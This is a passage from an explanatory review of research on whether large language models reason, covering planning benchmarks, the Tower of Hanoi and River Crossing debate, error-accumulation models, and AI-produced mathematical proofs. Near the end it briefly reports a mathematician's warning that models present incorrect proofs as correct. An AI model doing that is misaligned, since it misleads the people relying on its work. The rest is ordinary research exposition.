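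Later results have weakened the claim that models need an external verifier to plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to check its own plans by going through the actions in order, testing each one's preconditions and writing down the resulting state. If it found a mistake, it tried again using the failed plan and its criticism. Its accuracy on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, although Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that LLMs can't improve their plans in this way. The method didn't help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, on Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved its 245 tasks in a single attempt, with no verifier to correct it.

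The practical case for a verifier remains strong. VAL checked Gemini's plans only after the model had finished, and without such a checker a user would have had no reliable way to tell which plans were valid.

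## Long puzzles, and the difference between reasoning and execution

To solve a long puzzle, a model has to find a method and then carry it out without a mistake. Researchers call the second step *execution*. One wrong move among hundreds makes the answer wrong, so a model that fails on long puzzles may have no method, or may have a good method and make a mistake in executing it. *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study that Sébastien Bubeck calls wrong, started a long argument about which explanation is right.

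### Size, length and difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The size of the problem is the number of disks, N. To free the largest disk, the solver has to move the N − 1 others out of the way, and afterwards move them all back on top of it. The length of the shortest solution is therefore

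$$L(N) = 2L(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose, even when the solution is long. On the first move and every second move after it, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, returning to the first peg after the last. In between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, but otherwise the rule is the same for any number of disks.

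In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. Three pairs with a boat for two people need only 11 crossings, but each crossing takes more thought. There are 21 ways to fill the boat for the first crossing, and only 9 obey the rule. Some of those 9 are useless, because an actor who crosses alone can only row straight back.

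A much bigger version of the puzzle can be easier. With 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. Each actor always stays with their agent, so nobody breaks the rule.

| Puzzle | Size | Length of solution | Choosing a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 255 moves | Follow a fixed rule |
| River Crossing, boat for two | 3 pairs | 11 crossings | Check the boat and both banks, and look ahead |
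| River Crossing, boat for four | 100 pairs | 197 crossings | Repeat one pattern |

### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues published their study in June 2025 and revised it that November. Besides Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, they used a form of Blocksworld and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.

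The researchers paired reasoning models with ordinary ones, as they had in their AIME comparison. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each made 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with three pairs, often by the fourth crossing.

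As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but they wrote shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and that their thinking has a fundamental limit.

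### Output limits

The same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. One model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13.

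The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. But stopping early would leave a shorter list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, with the first typically around the 40th or 50th of the 255. They dropped the sizes above 12 disks from the revised study.

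Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi in stages. The model wrote only a few moves at a time, and each new prompt started from the position it had reached. In ten runs at each size, it still failed consistently from around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports similar loops when models worked on the puzzle in an interactive environment.

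So the length of the answer wasn't the main obstacle. But even when the work is split into stages, the risk of failure grows with the number of moves, because one wrong move ruins the run.

### Impossible crossings

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much more damaging. In the original study, the boat held three people even when there were six or more pairs. A three-person boat can take at most five pairs across without breaking the rule, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. A four-person boat is enough for any number of pairs.

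Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles and replied that most of the models had already failed at three pairs. That is a fair defence of their results for those models, but not all reasoning models of the time failed there. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two. It also reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a far smaller puzzle but one with very few safe choices.

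The solver can repeat one pattern throughout the puzzle with 100 pairs, so the model's success is less impressive than it sounds. It does show that the model could write out nearly 200 correct steps when each step was easy to choose.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This suggests the models had a correct method for puzzles far larger than the ones they failed to solve.

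Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. A model could indeed recall the program, but the method for Tower of Hanoi is just as well known, so their own test, which asks for a list of moves, mainly measures whether a model can carry the method out. Neither test shows whether a model could have discovered the method.

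### An algorithm in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues found that adding the algorithm to the prompt didn't improve models' accuracy on Tower of Hanoi. The models might already have known how to solve it, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the less familiar Checkers Jumping puzzle, where accuracy didn't improve either.

But with the algorithm they supplied for Checkers Jumping, the solver has to find the right moves by trying each possible move in turn and backing up at dead ends. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself, so this didn't test whether models can carry out a prescribed list of steps. A better test would supply a rule for choosing a good move from the current position, and later researchers used such a rule.

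### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the number of steps it can complete at that rate:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

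*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls H, the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate, the horizon length. If the model gets each step right with probability p, then for a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. So a model that cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.1% can complete tasks about ten times as long. To have an even chance of solving the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, it needs a p of about 0.9993.

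The formula also shows how a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A solver that knows the right method but makes mistakes on 1% of its moves would go from usually succeeding to almost always failing when the puzzle grows by four disks. A sharp drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model lacks a method.

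However, a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% success over 31 moves, p is about 0.998, and the model should have solved about 66% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy had collapsed by then. The chance of a mistake on each move must have been higher in the larger puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in how models choose tokens caused the collapse. They made R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with the usual random choice. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because a network can also give a wrong token the highest probability.

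Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula in which errors build up. They consider repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and Tower of Hanoi. At each step, the model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones, and it does so slightly inaccurately. The inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. When the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

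$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of different ways in which the model could go wrong. Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Suppose again that a model has a 95% chance of completing 31 moves. With q = 2, its chance of completing 255 moves is about 4%, compared with 66% under the horizon formula, which assumes constant, independent errors. The 4% figure is much closer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual performance, although q = 2 is only an illustrative value.

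Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The assumption of constant, independent errors did not fit the results well. Their formula mostly did, though it failed completely on one task until they changed the task. The good fit shows that accuracy can collapse without any change in how the model approaches the problem, but it doesn't prove that errors build up inside the network in the way they describe, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns of decline.

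None of this explains why models fail at River Crossing. A model that can write 31 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but goes wrong by the fourth crossing has trouble choosing the steps, and the solution's length has little to do with it. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of its common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "grape" is 17 and "stone" is −42, the total after those two words is −25.

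Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models got through more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made afterwards, possibly because training teaches an LLM to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

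Qwen3's reasoning models didn't have this problem. At turn 100 they were just as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than continue the text, or because the software had removed their earlier chains of thought.

The finding that errors lead to more errors matters for long tasks in which a model can recover from mistakes. It explains little of the collapse in Tower of Hanoi, where a single wrong move counts as failure. Success there depends on how long a model can go before its first error.

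Writing out the steps made a very large difference to that. When the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn, ordinary LLMs that answered directly couldn't manage more than about six. With a chain of thought, reasoning models could add this many while still getting at least 80% of the totals right:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
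| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. This doesn't show that GPT-5 could make 2,176 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. A model can add numbers in any order or in groups, but each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by the previous one.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small LLM that isn't a reasoning model, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

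The software called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. The model answered with the next move and the resulting position, which the software included in the next prompt. Because each call started afresh, the model never had to work with a long record of earlier moves.

The software also asked for each move at least three times and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer and the votes are independent, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right answer with probability

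$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%. Without voting, a model with the same p would have a 50% chance of completing 693 moves without an error.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. The software also threw away answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong much more often. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

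The million correct moves were mostly due to the system around the model. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and the software kept track of the position and filtered out errors. GPT-4.1-mini very reliably applied a stated rule to one position at a time. This is good evidence that it can execute a single step, but not that it could have planned the solution or carried it out alone.

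The method does not work for every puzzle, either. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied a strategy for Checkers Jumping that identifies the safe moves in any position, and again asked for one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy on those moves. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

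On the hardest moves, o4-mini usually chose a legal move but left out a checker when it wrote the new position, which contained a long row of identical letters. This error is a failure of execution, but it can't explain why the models Apple tested failed with only four checkers of each colour, where the rows are short.

Pushkin and Abbé got past the difficult moves by having the model predict eight moves at a time and combining predictions from different starting points. o4-mini then succeeded 76% of the time with 13 checkers of each colour, a puzzle that takes 195 moves. Voting on each move separately had failed at that size.

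### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated Apple's approach on six more recent models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, using nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size.

They argue that a model that truly reasons would get worse gradually, while a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But their own calculation for Tower of Hanoi contradicts this, since it shows that a small chance of error on each move is enough to cause a sudden collapse. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. Their results are better evidence that these models still have limits than of what causes those limits.

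Quanta Magazine gives no figures to support Bubeck's statement about GPT-5.5 and later models. These experiments neither confirm nor refute it, because the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at a low reasoning setting. The best indirect support is that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' large Blocksworld tasks, whereas the models in Apple's study had collapsed by 30 blocks. The tasks were different, so this shows only that the puzzle size at which models fail can increase a lot.

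Apple's measurements mostly hold up for the models tested, except on the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. Those models failed to write out solutions that would have fitted easily within their token limits, and the Spanish researchers found a similar failure in another model. The Tower of Hanoi results don't show that the models lacked any general ability to solve problems, because a model with the right method could produce the same results. The results on River Crossing with three pairs are better evidence that they lacked this ability, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's success suggests a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

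It is unclear why the chains of thought became shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote less per request on the Tower of Hanoi puzzles it couldn't solve. The models may have stopped looking for a solution, or they may have written out the start of the pattern and skipped the rest. Reading the chains of thought could help distinguish these two explanations, but the effect was strongest in o3-mini, and OpenAI doesn't release that model's full chains.

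Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group obtained results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems to apply algorithms reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. To test Bubeck's statement by that standard, researchers could give GPT-5.5 or a later model Tower of Hanoi with 8 to 12 disks and every solvable River Crossing puzzle with up to five pairs, without letting it run programs. They would need to record the first wrong move as well as the final score. If the model still failed, they could add a rule for choosing each move to the prompt and repeat the test. Improvement would mean the model had lacked a method, while failures at the same points would suggest a problem with execution.

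## Mathematics, from school problems to open conjectures

Researchers have tested LLMs on everything from school exercises to problems that nobody had solved. What a success shows depends on what they check.

A program can easily check a final answer, but a bad argument can still produce a right one. A student who "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of problems in theoretical physics, is based on the same concern that matching numbers don't show an argument is valid.

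Human graders can read the whole proof instead. This catches many bad arguments, but it takes experts' time, and a persuasive text can still fool them.

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic. But someone still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. For example, if a mistake in a definition left a function with no zeros, the theorem "every zero lies on this line" would be trivially true, and proving it would be worthless.

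A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody has solved, but the label "open" isn't completely reliable. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years before the label changed.

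### From olympiads to research questions

In early 2025, reasoning models were doing very well on competitions such as AIME, which ask only for a numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could write proofs. They had people grade 11 models' solutions to the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The first models they tested averaged less than 5% of the marks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, got about a quarter. The researchers concluded that LLMs were substantially limited in writing rigorous proofs.

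That was a fair conclusion about those models, but later models did better. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs, and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, later told Epoch AI, a research institute, that basically every frontier model had reached that standard.

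Research questions are harder to turn into a test because they must be new, solvable and unpublished. The First Proof project collects such questions from mathematicians and has people judge the proofs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions right in June 2026.

Adamczewski and Bloom set a much harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean, without human help and for at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none. AI systems had already solved several Erdős problems by then, so the list probably lacked many of the easier ones. Even so, when *Proof or Bluff?* came out, it would have been hard to imagine one model solving two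 open problems at that price.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for the hardest problems they could supply that had a definite, unpublished answer. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The 50 problems cover fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

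The software around the models in the test, called a harness, let them write and run programs. In one condition, they could also search the web.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. The problem it missed, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The person who wrote the problem had started from the equation, and the solution departs slightly from the terms of the question.

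Astra had at first seemed to get several more problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had supplied them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. In those cases Astra can't have been repeating a leaked answer key, because the key was wrong. But the rechecking began with disagreements, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert both made. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks. They found faulty evaluations, and the best models scored close to the maximum.

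Most problems in *TheoPhysEval* require the solver to adapt a known method. One concerns black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to change the equations, then solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Astra and Opus changed the equations correctly, but Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as earlier models gave the old answer to an edited competition problem.

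The models still relied heavily on memory. One question uses notation that a human solver couldn't understand without looking up the paper it comes from, yet some models solved it without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But a model that remembers the formulas still has to do the calculation, just as a physicist who looked them up would.

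The 98% score comes from a single run on 50 problems, so Astra's true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be as low as 89%. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that problems leaked. They also graded only the final numbers, although most of these would be very hard to reach with a bad argument. All the problems came ready-made, so the test didn't cover another part of research: dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, current models are poor at this.

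### The unit distance problem

Put *n* points on a flat surface. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős asked this in 1946.

A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. The same grid does better with a different unit of length. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes 1, it has about 8*n* unit distances. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in even more ways, and with these Erdős reached

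$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would eventually stay below *n* to the power 1 + ε. Most mathematicians agreed.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved them wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of its proof. The points of a grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theorists study many larger number systems of this kind. The numbers in such a system form a regular lattice of points in a space made of *f* planes, where *f* can be as large as one likes. The construction goes like this:

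1. Choose a system with very many numbers whose distance from zero is exactly 1 in every plane.
2. Take the lattice points inside a large box. Adding one of the chosen numbers to a point gives another lattice point, exactly 1 away in every plane.
3. Keep one plane and discard the rest. No two points land in the same place, and the distances of 1 remain.

This gives at most $B^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12 A^f$ pairs, where *A* and *B* don't depend on *f* and *A* is larger than *B*. With *n* points, the number of pairs is therefore at least

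$$\tfrac12\, n^{\log A/\log B}$$

and the exponent is a fixed number above 1. For this to work, *f* has to grow without the lattice thinning out. Number theorists had long known of systems that behave this way, but hardly anyone had connected them with points on a flat surface.

The exponent in the shortened proof is only just above 1, at about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 1.014114. Even with that exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when *n* grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹. Nobody has shown that the true exponent is below 4/3, the upper bound that mathematicians proved in 1984.

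According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent to improve the presentation. So people chose the problem and polished the text, but they didn't guide the mathematics. Sawin later simplified the proof by noticing that the construction needs only one prime, where the model had used many.

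Outside mathematicians, including Litt, read the proof and found it correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof. This version assumes two older theorems without proving them, and the researchers compared the statements of those theorems with the original publications by hand. A separate Lean version relies on the same two theorems.

Sawin also explains why people had missed the construction. Replacing Erdős's grid with another fixed number system only reproduces Erdős's result, so there seemed to be no reason to expect that changing the system would help. The improvement appears only when the systems keep growing while the primes stay fixed. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians, had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and found none. A model that only tried the obvious variation on a known method would have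 failed in the same way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula predicts how many there are up to any number *x*. For a million it gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that the error never gets much larger than the square root of *x*:

$$\left|\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\right| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

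Here π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, the integral is the prediction and *C* is a constant. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. By Alpöge's account, they worked on it together for weeks. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. The proof is based on a method for a related problem about polynomials, which depends on counting some zeros more than once. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, so Claude proposed imitating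 it with a very long chain of operations from the theory of automorphic forms. Alpöge, who has little expertise in that area, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes four checks that finished without errors the next day. The whole proof compiled, it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and both Lean's own kernel and a second, independently written one accepted it. Rubinstein also explains why the theorems in the code correctly express the hypothesis. Readers can compare them with an independent formal statement that mathematicians had already written for Lean's main library (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Rubinstein's checks also confirmed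 a much shorter version of the proof that appeared on 25 November.

The proof is therefore correct, but people don't yet understand all of it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

It is much harder to say how much of the achievement is due to the model. In August 2026, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, though Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. The autumn attempt used Alpöge's ideas, which suggests that they mattered, but the model may also have been better by then, and it had far more time. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could give the same model the problem again without Alpöge's ideas, ideally before the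 proof enters any training data.

### Counting the solved problems

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) partly addresses this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then checking which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved within six months, by AI systems or by people with heavy AI help. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a full year was four.

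In the same count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This bears on a doubt that many mathematicians had in May about the unit distance result, which was a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who wrote one of the comments on the result, first misheard it as a proof and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample. His doubt was reasonable about that one result, but it doesn't fit what AI systems have done since.

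OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. It described 63% of the results as full solutions, so the model fully solved around 6% of the problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results, close to djbinder's figure.

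OpenAI says that almost every one of these results came from one agent working from one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). This makes them better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without a mathematician's help. But the company published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders have to rely on its statement for the rest.

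### Whether a new proof shows reasoning

The proofs about unit distances and the Riemann hypothesis were new, so the model did not recall them. A simple template is also very unlikely to have produced them, because each proof had to fit many steps together and a checker would have rejected it if any step had failed.

Kambhampati's objection that a model can recombine remembered steps is partly right. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier work in number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of those colleagues, thinks a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample with the same effort, but that nobody had a reason to assemble one. She also points out that the model's paper didn't cite closely related work. Mathematicians would assume a human author hadn't read that work, but they can't explain the omission that way for a model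 trained on nearly everything.

The usual reply is that human mathematicians recombine methods too. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* says that a graduate student who had done what the model did would now be a celebrity. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, and he had used it several times in unexpected places. Two of OpenAI's October solutions used the same trick, on problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers have also borrowed from AI, adapting the technique behind the unit distance result within a week to disprove another major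 conjecture.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that recombining existing methods is the opposite of reasoning. Recombination requires choosing methods, adapting them and noticing when they don't fit, which counts as reasoning when a person does it. But the reply doesn't show that the model is as inventive as the person, because a model that has memorised most of the literature may need less invention to reach the same proof.

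Gowers suggests a way to measure the size of the leap. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them complete the proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible series. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that this is fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem. The measure is informal, and hints that seem obvious afterwards may not have been obvious before. Still, it replaces a yes-or-no argument about recombination with a question of degree, and experts could apply it to the later proofs.

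None of these results shows that a model is reliable on ordinary problems. Someone who runs a model on thousands of open problems and keeps the proofs that pass a check can get spectacular results even if the model rarely succeeds. Wood warns that the published successes leave out the incorrect proofs that models presented as correct, and that producing a convincing proof may be easier for a model than producing a correct one. Skill at hard mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at easy problems either. Older reasoning models did well on MATH-500 but badly on the question about Alice's friends. *TheoPhysEval* is better evidence of reliability than any single famous proof, because the researchers fixed the 50 problems in advance and reported every failure. It supports a high success rate for Astra on well-posed physics calculations that have a definite answer, when it can use tools.

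## What happens inside the model when it solves a problem

A new, correct proof shows that the model didn't recall it, but not how the model found it. To test the premise about internal process, researchers have to study the numbers that the network computes between reading a problem and choosing a token. With full access to a model, they can record all of these numbers and change any of them, but it is hard to work out what the numbers represent.

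### Probes and interventions

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. If $h^{(l)}$ is the list for one token after layer $l$, then

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which copy information from other tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ comes from a block of artificial neurons that works on each token separately.

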